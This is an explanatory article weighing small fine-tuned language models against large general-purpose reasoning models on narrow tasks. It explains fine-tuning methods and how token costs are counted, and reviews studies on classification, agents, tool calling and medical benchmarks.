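# Small Fine-Tuned Models versus Large General-Purpose Reasoning Models on Domain Tasks, and How to Count Token Cost

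## Small fine-tuned models, large reasoning models and how tokens are billed

A language model is a program that reads and writes text. Many organisations now use one for a single recurring job, such as sorting documents. They can pay a company like OpenAI or Anthropic for each use of a large general-purpose model, or they can download a small model and train it further for that job alone. Practitioners disagree about which does better, and much of the disagreement is about how to count the cost.

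*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how Essential AI sorted 23.6 billion web documents by its own twelve categories, such as subject matter, type of page and technical correctness. The company first had an open model with 32 billion parameters label some of the documents. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) It then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on those labels and ran it over all the documents, which took about a week on 512 graphics processors. The small model came within 3% of the larger one on agreement between annotators, corrected for chance. The gap was 14% on a measure of how far the categories overlap.

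Most firms have less to sort, perhaps a million contracts or customer letters, but they face the same choice. They need to know whether the small model is as effective, measured by accuracy or a similar score, and what each model costs.

In this dispute, a small model has roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer and runs on one graphics processor, while a large one has hundreds of billions or more. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, list the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. According to *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025), a model with 175 billion parameters takes up more than 300 gigabytes of memory across several data-centre processors, while one with a few billion runs on a laptop or a phone. Essential AI's labeller, at 32 billion parameters, falls between the two classes, so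 its 3% gap is not direct evidence of how a small model compares with the largest ones.

Models read and write text in tokens, and providers charge by the token. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same page can contain a different number of tokens for different models. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company designs chips for small models, point out that simply switching to a tokenizer that cuts text more finely raises a chip's score for tokens per unit of energy. For the same reason, prices per token are not directly comparable across model families.

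The language model is also only one part of a working system. Engineers call the model the backbone and everything around it the harness, which includes the instructions, the tools the model can use, any search step that fetches extra material, the memory of earlier steps, and the limits on how long the model may run or write. In a sorting job the harness is simple. A program sends the backbone a document with the firm's rules in front of it, then files the label that comes back. In an agent, where the model works through many steps and acts on what it finds, the harness does much more, and a weak result may come from the harness rather than the backbone.

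### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights by training it further on examples or rewards from one task or field. The model has already learned language and general knowledge from an enormous amount of text.

In supervised fine-tuning, the firm collects pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as a letter and its correct label. Given the letter, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct token, and repeats this across all the pairs. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the goal as choosing the weights that maximise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the input and yₜ is the token at position t of the desired output.

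Everything then depends on the labels. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out financial documents worth an analyst's time, and in Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) its researchers recount that they first bought labels from non-experts. Models trained on those labels did poorly, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. So they trained a model on the bought labels, ran it over the same documents, and sent their own investors only the cases where model and label disagreed. Their reason for training at all was that the investors could make these judgments easily but got stuck when they tried to explain them, and a prompt can carry only what somebody manages to put into words. (The model they tuned had 235 billion parameters, so it's not an example of a small one.)

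Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the firm with a complete new copy of the model for each task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. The original weights stay frozen, and the training program adds a small set of new ones beside them. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Hu and colleagues add the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer computes

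h = W₀x + BAx

and training touches only A and B. B starts out as all zeros, which means the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training begins. The saving comes from r, the rank, which can be very small. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters, a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 has about 151 million entries; with r = 4, A and B together have about 98,000. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file for one task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions of the model for a hundred tasks would then take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

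In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across a wide range of ranks. LoRA did as well on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the dataset held more information than the added weights could store. It also worked better when applied to all the layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. A firm with one narrow task will usually have a modest dataset, so LoRA seems a safe default for it.

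In distillation, a larger model that already does the job (the teacher) supervises the training of a smaller one (the student), so the labels need not come from people. Essential AI used this method. In its original form, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe it, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. If the teacher gives a letter 70% for "complaint" and 28% for "cancellation", the student learns that the letter is borderline, which the label "complaint" alone would not show. In other versions, the teacher writes complete outputs for the student to imitate, or the student writes them and the teacher scores them, so that training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. One weakness is that the student can learn the teacher's errors, and a test that uses the teacher's answers as the key will not catch them.

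Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way to score answers, not example answers. The model makes several attempts at each training problem, a grader (a simple program or another model) scores them, and the training program makes the attempts that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. This suits tasks where a good solution is easy to check and hard to write. But a score carries little information. Thinking Machines estimates that one attempt yields about one bit, whereas a labelled text yields more the longer it is. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the training run could provide at most about 320,000 bits. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and in these experiments rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Because each attempt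 yields so little information, training takes many attempts, and the firm pays for the tokens in each, plus the grader's tokens if the grader is a model.

Fine-tuning has drawbacks whichever method is used. A small model holds fewer facts than a large one because storage for facts grows with the number of parameters. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* notes that tuning for one field also gives up some general ability, and that a firm has to repeat the tuning for each new model or field. OpenAI, the largest provider, closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Most firms that want to tune a model today will therefore start from one with downloadable weights.

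### What a reasoning model does before it answers

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. It restates the problem, tries an approach, sometimes abandons it, and checks a result, and all of this text is still available to it when it writes the part the user sees. According to *AdaptThink* (2025), developers usually produce this ability either by very large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify, or by fine-tuning on reasoning that another model has written. A firm would use the same techniques on its own task. Small models can reason too. Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to reason through financial questions. So a model's size and whether it reasons before answering are separate distinctions, although the usual comparison is between a small tuned model that answers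 briefly and a large one that reasons at length.

The intermediate steps consist of reasoning tokens. OpenAI says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Customers can see how many were used but not their content, and pay the output price for them.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though not every model offers every level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the setting changes only the amount of computation the model spends on a request, not its weights. The paper also reports that on tasks a model solved at every level, the highest level could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

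OpenAI recommends the reasoning setting "none" for classification where speed matters and reasoning doesn't help, but does not offer it on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest models. A firm that uses either one will pay for some reasoning on documents that may not need it. The firm can cap the number of tokens the model generates, but the cap covers both reasoning and answer, so if the model reaches it while still reasoning, the firm pays for those tokens and gets no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

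### What a query costs

Providers bill four main kinds of token. Input tokens are what the customer sends: instructions, documents, earlier conversation. Cached input tokens are the part of the input that repeats the opening of a recent request, such as the same rules in front of every document; the provider has kept its work on that part and charges much less for it. Reasoning tokens come next, and then visible output, the answer itself. The last two usually share one price. This gives the basic formula:

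cost per query = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (reasoning tokens × output price) + (visible output tokens × output price)

Take a firm whose rules and examples fill 4,000 tokens, identical every time. Each document has 1,000 tokens, which is about the average in Essential AI's collection. Suppose the model reasons for 900 tokens and then writes a label with a short justification, 100 tokens in all. With the prices for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Pricing*, as of September 2026, the bill for one document comes to 6.4 cents:

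| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1,000 | $10 | $0.010 |
| Cached input | 4,000 | $1 | $0.004 |
| Reasoning | 900 | $50 | $0.045 |
| Visible output | 100 | $50 | $0.005 |
| Total | 6,000 | | $0.064 |

A million documents cost $64,000, or half that if the firm can wait for OpenAI's batch service. The firm also pays a small extra charge to store the rules in the cache, and pays it again whenever the stored copy expires. Anthropic, for instance, charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, and the first later request that reuses the text saves enough to cover the extra charge.

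Reasoning makes up 15% of the tokens in this example and 70% of the cost. If the model reasoned for 9,000 tokens instead of 900, the bill per document would rise from 6 cents to 47, even if the visible answer stayed the same. These proportions are plausible. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. An estimate based on the length of the question and answer would be far too low.

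Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The same query would cost about 4.9 cents at those prices if it used the same number of tokens. But a different model would use a different number, so a model that is cheaper per token can cost more per task.

When the harness calls the backbone several times, the firm applies the formula to each call and adds up the results. The total can grow quickly because each call usually resends the whole history. If an agent takes ten steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the provider bills 1,000 input tokens for the first call, 2,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 55,000 input tokens for 10,000 tokens of distinct text. Caching removes much, but not all, of that cost.

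A firm that runs a small model on its own or rented hardware pays by the hour. Its price per token is the hourly cost divided by the number of tokens processed in that hour, so idle time makes each token more expensive. Essential AI kept its machines fully used and processed about 260,000 documents per processor-hour. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a million documents would cost about $8. That is several thousand times less than the $64,000 above, but it excludes labelling and training costs and comes from a very small model that did no reasoning. This calculation also counts wrong labels the same as right ones, so some evaluators instead divide total spending by the number of correct answers.

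## The case for small fine-tuned models on narrow tasks

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for small models. The group works at NVIDIA, the chip maker, and writes about agents, but most of the argument applies equally to a firm that sorts letters. They argue that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an agent makes to its underlying language model, suit those calls better than large models do, and are bound to cost less. In Arize's transcript of a talk, *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak calls the paper a position piece that brings together existing observations. Some of its premises rest on measurements and others on the group's own estimates.

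An agent's harness sends its language model the same few kinds of request over and over, each in a long prompt that confines a general model to one small job. The group argues that a model trained for that job should do it just as well. They looked at three open-source agents and judged that specialised small models could reliably handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, and did not run small models in the agents to test them.

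The next premise is that a small model can be trained to use the one output format it needs, whereas a general model has learned many and will occasionally pick the wrong one. This matters because a program reads most of what an agent's backbone writes and may fail if the format is wrong. The premise is plausible, but Belcak and colleagues give no error rates for either kind of model.

Measurements support the claim that small models can learn narrow tasks. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of commonsense and code while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are now old, which weakens the comparison, though perhaps less than it seems. A small model only has to be good enough for its job, and a job like sorting letters doesn't get harder when a stronger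 general model comes out.

They also write that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times "cheaper" than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, measured in time, energy and arithmetic operations rather than price. They cite one survey and three web articles for this. The range is roughly what you'd expect from the sizes alone, because a language model multiplies every weight it uses once for each token it writes, and 70 to 175 billion is 10 to 25 times 7 billion.

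A firm's savings also depend on how busy its hardware is. In October 2026, Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the energy used by Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre processor. Each token took 994 millijoules when the processor served one user and 347 when it served sixteen at once. A firm with few requests can therefore use nearly three times as much energy per token as one that serves many users at once.

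Belcak and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because a broad command of language helps everywhere. They reply that the studies behind this belief hold the architecture fixed and leave out fine-tuning, that agents break problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding adds little, and that a small model is cheap enough to reason at length. However, every reasoning token uses up some of the saving. The group would also often use a large model to break the problem into pieces, and NVIDIA's own summary of the paper describes mixed systems that reserve large models for work that needs their general ability.

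Another objection is about economies of scale. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its processors full, while a firm with one specialised model often can't, and the firm must also pay people to maintain the system. The group largely concedes this point, calling the economics "highly case-specific" and the question unsettled.

### Why training can beat a prompt

A firm's labels reflect many small decisions, such as counting a letter that both complains and cancels as a cancellation, or a sarcastic thank-you as a complaint. A general model can follow the decisions written in its prompt but has to guess at the rest. Bridgewater's investors had trouble explaining their own judgments. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, an account of a classifier they built at Airbnb, compare the problem to a school exercise in which children write instructions for making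 a sandwich and the teacher deliberately follows them too literally.

Training on a few thousand labelled examples teaches a model the names of the categories, the exact form of the output, and where the line falls between one category and the next, without anyone having to write these rules down. If the task needs little beyond that, a large model's extra knowledge adds little.

An older study, *LoRA Land* (2024), shows the pattern across 31 public tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tuned ten open models, the largest with 8.5 billion parameters, on each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best tuned model for each task averaged 0.756 and GPT-4 averaged 0.661. Predibase, the company behind the study, sells fine-tuning, and the prompts put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. They gave it short instructions and at most one example, and didn't ask it to reason step by step, which probably explains its score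 of 0.373 on grade-school mathematics.

The individual task scores are more useful than the average. On naming the topics of Reuters news stories, GPT-4 scored 0.014 and the best tuned model scored 0.479. On classifying the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19, the scores were 0.309 and 0.843. GPT-4 could surely tell what a news story was about, so it presumably didn't know the dataset's naming conventions. GPT-4 did better on writing code, by 0.829 to 0.433, and on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, by 0.774 to 0.589. On those two tasks, learning a dataset's conventions could not make up for the tuned models' missing knowledge and skill.

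*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) finds something similar with models newer than GPT-4, which is long out of date. It studies a decision question-answering systems constantly face, whether to answer the user or first ask what the user means. After a conversation about two credit cards, a question about "this credit card" is ambiguous. If the user has said that they work in the Northeast division, a question about "this division" is clear, even though it looks much the same. The three IBM researchers built a dataset of about 3,900 conversations, used 3,509 to tune small models with LoRA, and kept 383 for testing. The clear examples include easy ones and hard ones, which look ambiguous until one reads the earlier conversation.

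This is how often each model made the right decision:

| Model | Ambiguous (104) | Clear, easy (200) | Clear, hard (79) | All (383) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, tuned | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, prompt only | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt only | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 79.4% |

Tuning moved Granite-4.1-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, from last place to first. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised slightly more of the truly ambiguous questions than the tuned model did, but it scored lower because it also asked for clarification on more than half of the hard clear questions and over a quarter of the easy ones. GPT-4o, a much older model, asked too rarely but scored higher overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. A program that always answered "clear" would have scored 72.8%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.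 The models seem to differ more in how readily they ask for clarification than in how well they understand the conversation.

The prompt included little guidance on when to ask a question. He et al. gave every untuned model the same instructions, with no worked examples, and did not adapt the wording to any of them. A firm that noticed GPT-5.6 Sol asking too many questions could tell it to ask fewer, which would probably close part of the gap.

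The hard clear examples taught the tuned models when to answer rather than ask for clarification. When He and colleagues removed them from the training data of another 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on hard clear questions fell from 87.3% to 35.4%, while its accuracy on ambiguous ones rose from 84.6% to 97.1%. The model now asked too often, much like GPT-5.6 Sol.

People don't fully agree on where the line belongs either. Two of the researchers separately labelled 80 of the test examples and disagreed on four, all among the 20 hard clear ones. That is a fifth of the hard clear examples in a small sample, whereas the tuned model matched the official answer on 96% of such examples. The model seems to have learned this team's convention very closely. A firm with its own convention would want that, but it is a narrower achievement than recognising ambiguity better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

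The test is also biased against large models, because many of its hard cases are questions that a large model had already misjudged. To produce hard examples of clear questions, the researchers asked Mistral-Large-3 to write ambiguous ones and kept many of those that human reviewers judged to be clear.

### A classifier in production

Airbnb's classifier is better evidence because it runs in production and was compared with models from 2026. It checks whether content breaks the company's policy on transparent pricing and payment. The system calls it thousands of times a minute, and it must answer within 200 milliseconds because nothing can appear on the site until the check is done. A false alarm blocks legitimate content.

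Gibson and Elmalaha fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open model with about 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of the company's own examples. They then compared it with open and proprietary models on 10,000 examples held back from training, giving every model the same prompt of about 400 words. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags).

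Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. The model usually answered in 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its answers came within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of about 0.88, but it typically took about 900 milliseconds and sometimes several seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about as slow. Letting the proprietary models reason for longer made no real difference to their accuracy.

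Gibson and Elmalaha also wrote a much longer prompt of 2,700 words, with worked examples and common false alarms. It raised the proprietary models' scores by one to three points, roughly level with the tuned model. This complicates the argument about prompts, because a sufficiently detailed prompt conveyed Airbnb's policy to a large model more or less completely. The prompt helped much less with the models that were fast enough for the job, and they stayed well behind. The tuned model and the proprietary models were therefore nearly matched on quality, and the tuned model's advantage was that it reached that quality quickly and cheaply.

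Another advantage of the tuned model is that it returns a score, so Airbnb can choose the threshold for blocking content. GPT-6.1 Sol returns only a verdict and tends to flag too much, and changing that means rewriting the prompt. The score also gives the tuned model an edge in the comparison, since Gibson and Elmalaha report its F1 at the threshold that works best on the test examples themselves. With 10,000 examples this effect should be small, and they found that plain accuracy ranks the models in nearly the same order.

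The claim that the small model costs 1% as much depends on traffic. One rented processor can run this model for thousands of requests a minute at a fixed price, while a provider's bill grows with every request. Using list prices from October 2026, Gibson and Elmalaha put the break-even point at roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. If it is 30, then at 3,000 requests a minute the provider costs 100 times as much as the processor, which gives the 1%. At 300 a minute the ratio would be ten, and at 10 a minute the provider would be cheaper. The calculation understates the provider's cost by assuming more discounted cached input than Airbnb saw in practice, and understates the small model's cost by leaving out the labels and the engineers.

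Gibson and Elmalaha would use a large model with a good prompt, instead of tuning, for tasks that have little traffic or whose rules change from week to week.

### Small models inside agents

Classification is an easy case for small models because the answer is one label. Belcak and colleagues make the bolder claim that small models can do much of the work of agents, and two experiments test parts of that claim.

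The study with the more striking result deserves less weight. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter model, which Meta released in 2022, to call software tools. The 187,542 training examples came from ToolBench, a collection built around more than 16,000 real online services. Each followed ToolBench's required format of a thought, then an action, then the input for that action. The model passed 77.55% of 1,100 test requests from the same collection. ChatGPT passed 26%, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned for ToolBench passed 30.18% at best, and Claude passed 2.73%.

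A three-to-one win over ChatGPT by a model of this size is suspicious. Another copy of ChatGPT judged whether each attempt had solved the problem, and the procedure did not require the calls to run on live services. A model trained on nearly 200,000 model solutions is very good at producing text that looks like one, whether or not the calls would work. *ToolLLM* (2023), the paper that introduced ToolBench, found that this kind of judge agreed with people 87.1% of the time on whether an attempt passed. Random misjudgment therefore can't account for a gap of 51 points, but a bias towards the familiar format might. Claude's score of 2.73% also suggests such a bias, as it is hard to read as a measure of how well Claude could use tools.

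Jhandi and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, list the close match between their training data and their test as a limitation, and say that the model may not generalize to other collections of tools. The competing models are also very different from the large reasoning models of 2026. The experiment does show that a very small model can learn a rigid output format thoroughly, which is the least contested of Belcak and colleagues' premises.

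Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a more informative result in *Search, Do not Guess*, because they found out why a small model was failing before they trained it. They studied agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents several times, such as when one fact is needed to find the next. Small models searched less than large ones, although the researchers had expected them to search more because they hold fewer facts. Qwen3-1.7B searched 1.72 times per question and often made up an answer.

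Distillation, the obvious remedy, worked poorly. Liu and colleagues trained the small model to imitate successful answers to HotpotQA questions by a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The small model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose only from 42.3 to 47.9, while the teacher scored 60.3. The gain was small because the teacher sometimes skipped a search when it already had the fact in its weights, and the small model learned to skip the search without having the fact.

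One experiment confirmed that the small model's weak point was finding information. Liu and colleagues took 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly and gave the small model the documents the teacher had found. The small model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%, which shows that it could mostly reason to an answer once it had the right text.

So they changed the training data. They threw out every attempt in which the teacher relied on memory, partly by filtering for phrases such as "I remember", and kept those in which it searched for everything. They call this the Always-Search Policy. Trained this way, the small model searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6 on HotpotQA, close to the 58.2 of an untuned model with 8 billion parameters and not far from the teacher. It also held up when the training questions came from one dataset and the test questions from another:

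| Test | Qwen3-1.7B, untuned | Qwen3-1.7B, always searching | Qwen3-32B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (source of training data) | 42.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.8 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| Frames | 15.2 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

The last two rows are harder search problems. The tuned model improved on both but still scored well below the larger model, with less than half its score on BrowseComp-Plus. Belcak and colleagues would say that a good harness should divide such problems into simpler ones. In these tests the model must divide the problems itself, and the tuned model does this less well than Qwen3-32B.

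Liu and colleagues also tried letting the small model answer from memory when it was most confident. When it did so for only the top 5% of search queries, it lost 4.8 points, while Qwen3-32B lost 0.3. A small model in an agent should therefore look everything up, which means more searches and more text to read on each question. Qwen3-32B is mid-sized by 2026 standards, so matching it is weak evidence about how small models compare with the largest ones. The harness also used a separate, larger model to condense the documents before the small one read them, so the results don't reflect the small model's ability alone.

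### The task or the template

In all of these studies, the small model learned from examples that resemble the test, so it is hard to tell from the score how much it learned about the task itself. One experiment shows how much a model's score can differ from its understanding of the task.

Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, used a 2024 test with 5,760 questions about compass directions. A typical question asks in which direction a lake lies if somebody is walking south along its east shore (west). Another asks for the direction of the sea if somebody is walking south along the east shore of an island (east). A program generated all the questions from six templates by varying the directions, the verb (walking, cycling, unicycling) and the person.

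Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 4.38%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing randomly among the eight directions. It usually went wrong by repeating a direction from the question, and putting 400 solved examples in the prompt raised its score only to 20%. After training on about 78% of the questions, it scored 100%.

The questions are easier than they look. The direction of travel never affects the answer, and neither does turning round, which happens in two of the templates. In four templates the answer is the opposite of the side the person is on, and in the two about islands it is the same as that side. A few lines of ordinary code would get every question right. To see what the model had picked up, Andreakis and colleagues trained it again and again, each time leaving out some part of the data, and tested it on what they had left out:

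| Left out of training | Score |
|---|---|
| The verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100% |
| Questions beginning "She is" | 100% |
| The template about a road | 100% |
| All questions with one particular answer, such as north | 93.89% |
| Every template except the simplest one about a lake | 58.73% |
| Questions that mention north-east or south-west | 33.33% |

New verbs and people made no difference, so the model had not simply memorised whole sentences. But the model trained only on the lake template answered every island question with the exact opposite of the right answer. It had learned to reverse the direction of the shore. Somebody who understood what a shore was would not need separate training for islands. When training left out north-east and south-west, the model could not work out how they relate to the other six directions.

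Andreakis and colleagues then built a new training set with different vocabulary. Their first versions failed on particular templates, scoring zero on one about a bandstand in the middle of a park, for instance. Each time, the researchers added paraphrases of the sentences that had caused trouble and trained the model again. The score rose to 99.91%, with five errors left, all on questions about unicycling beside a road. After they added paraphrases of the road template, it reached 100%. Because the researchers had used test errors to revise the training data, the final score doesn't show whether the skill carries over to sentences they hadn't prepared the model for. Three other models with 0.8 to 2 billion parameters also reached 100% on the same data.

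The researchers conclude that the model matches sentence patterns and does not represent physical space. As further evidence, they tested the models from the leave-out experiments on StepGame, another set of puzzles about directions that require several steps. The models scored between 12.7% and 14.9%, compared with 14.2% for the untrained model and about 11% for guessing, so the training had not carried over to these puzzles.

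Their paper also compares the 100% with scores for large models, including 92% for OpenAI's o1 and 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those scores come from studies from 2024 and 2025. Andreakis and colleagues did not run any newer large model, so their result doesn't show whether a small tuned model beats the large reasoning models of late 2026 on this test. A model that reasons through each question could probably also handle a seventh template, which theirs can't.

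A model that has learned the templates is enough for some jobs, such as processing a firm's forms if they come in only six layouts. But the robots that Andreakis and colleagues have in mind will hear directions in wording that no program generated, so the 100% result is misleading for that use.

The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' study of clarifying questions. When the system had already retrieved documents, their best tuned model was right on all 196 test examples, which is suspiciously good for a subtle judgment. In that part of the data, annotators wrote the ambiguous questions under instructions to refer to a type of thing, such as a park, without naming one. The clear questions came from ordinary existing conversations, so a model could score well by noticing how the annotators phrased things. He and colleagues also tested a tuned model on two new subjects, banking and telecoms,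 where it got 92.6% and 90.2% right, but they made the new ambiguous and hard clear examples by the same process as the old ones. The skill therefore carries over to new subjects, but it may not carry over to questions written by other people.

Airbnb's test is less exposed to this problem because its examples come from the company's own users, who don't follow a template. But the held-back examples can only contain kinds of violation that Airbnb had already collected, and people who want to get around a pricing policy will keep inventing new ones.

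## The case for large general-purpose models

Those who favour large general-purpose models think that many jobs, like Airbnb's, keep producing cases that a small model's fine-tuning data doesn't contain. A large model has learned from text on nearly every subject, so an unusual case is less likely to be new to it. It also needs no labelled examples, so a firm can start using it immediately and edit the prompt when its rules change. Providers pay to keep improving these models, and a firm that rents one can switch to its successor. A firm with a fine-tuned small model has to train again to benefit from a better base model.

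Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have built specialised models for years and have plenty of exam questions to test them on.

### Medprompt

In 2023 one of the strongest medical models was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning one of its own large models. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it by improving only the prompt for GPT-4, which had no special medical training. Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

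The method is called Medprompt. Before the test, GPT-4 writes a step-by-step explanation for each question in a training set with known answers, and a program discards every explanation that ends in the wrong answer. For each test question, the program finds the five training questions closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt with their explanations. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, and its most frequent answer is used. The choices are in a different order each time because GPT-4 slightly favours certain positions in a list.

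GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with an ordinary five-example prompt and 90.2% with Medprompt, while Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. Medprompt called its model five times per question, and Med-PaLM 2's method needed up to 44 calls. Medprompt's largest gain, 3.4 points, came from explanations that GPT-4 wrote itself. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

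Researchers who keep adjusting a prompt can end up fitting it to the test questions. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset and didn't look at it until the end. Across nine medical datasets, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had not overfitted. Their prompting method, Medprompt, contains nothing specific to medicine, and it raised GPT-4's scores by 7.3 points on average over a bare prompt on exams in nursing, law, accounting and other subjects.

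The result is limited evidence about small models because both models were large. Google had tuned Med-PaLM 2, and Microsoft had prompted GPT-4. Medprompt also searches a pool of questions with known answers, and a firm with such a pool could use it for fine-tuning instead. GPT-4's lead varied, and was only 82.0% to 81.8% on PubMedQA, where the model answers a question from the abstract of a research paper.

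A year later, general models no longer needed the elaborate prompt. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on the MedQA questions. It scored 96.0% with no examples in the prompt, and adding five examples lowered its score. To check that it wasn't remembering published answers, they also tested it on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which was held after the model's training data ended. It scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

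This pattern makes people reluctant to invest in tuning. A hospital that had built a system around GPT-4 could have gained almost six points on MedQA just by changing models. It would have paid more per question, though, and Nori and colleagues still saw a use for the older GPT-4o when budgets were limited.

### Newer medical comparisons

MedQA is now too easy to separate the best models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test, with 61 models run on 30 public medical benchmarks. It ranks the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each one beats the others. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, the average win rate rose steadily with size, from 0.37 for the smallest group, which includes models with 4 billion parameters, to 0.65 for proprietary models.

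Model size mattered most on questions that required recalling many facts. On the easy part of a medical-code benchmark, the large open models averaged 0.945 and the smallest models 0.414. On MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark, the gap shrank to 0.14, but only because the large open models also scored poorly, at about 0.29.

Large models don't always need many tokens. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning switched off) were among the top five and used fewer than 500 tokens per question. GLM 4.7, an open model with nearly the same win rate as GPT-5.2, used about 2,700. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, running GLM 4.7 cost more per question than calling the cheapest proprietary models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost roughly ten times as much as the other proprietary models. Gemini came first with a win rate of 0.663, but GPT-5.1 reached 0.640 at a far lower cost.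 GLM 4.7 is a large model, so these figures mostly show how much large models differ from one another.

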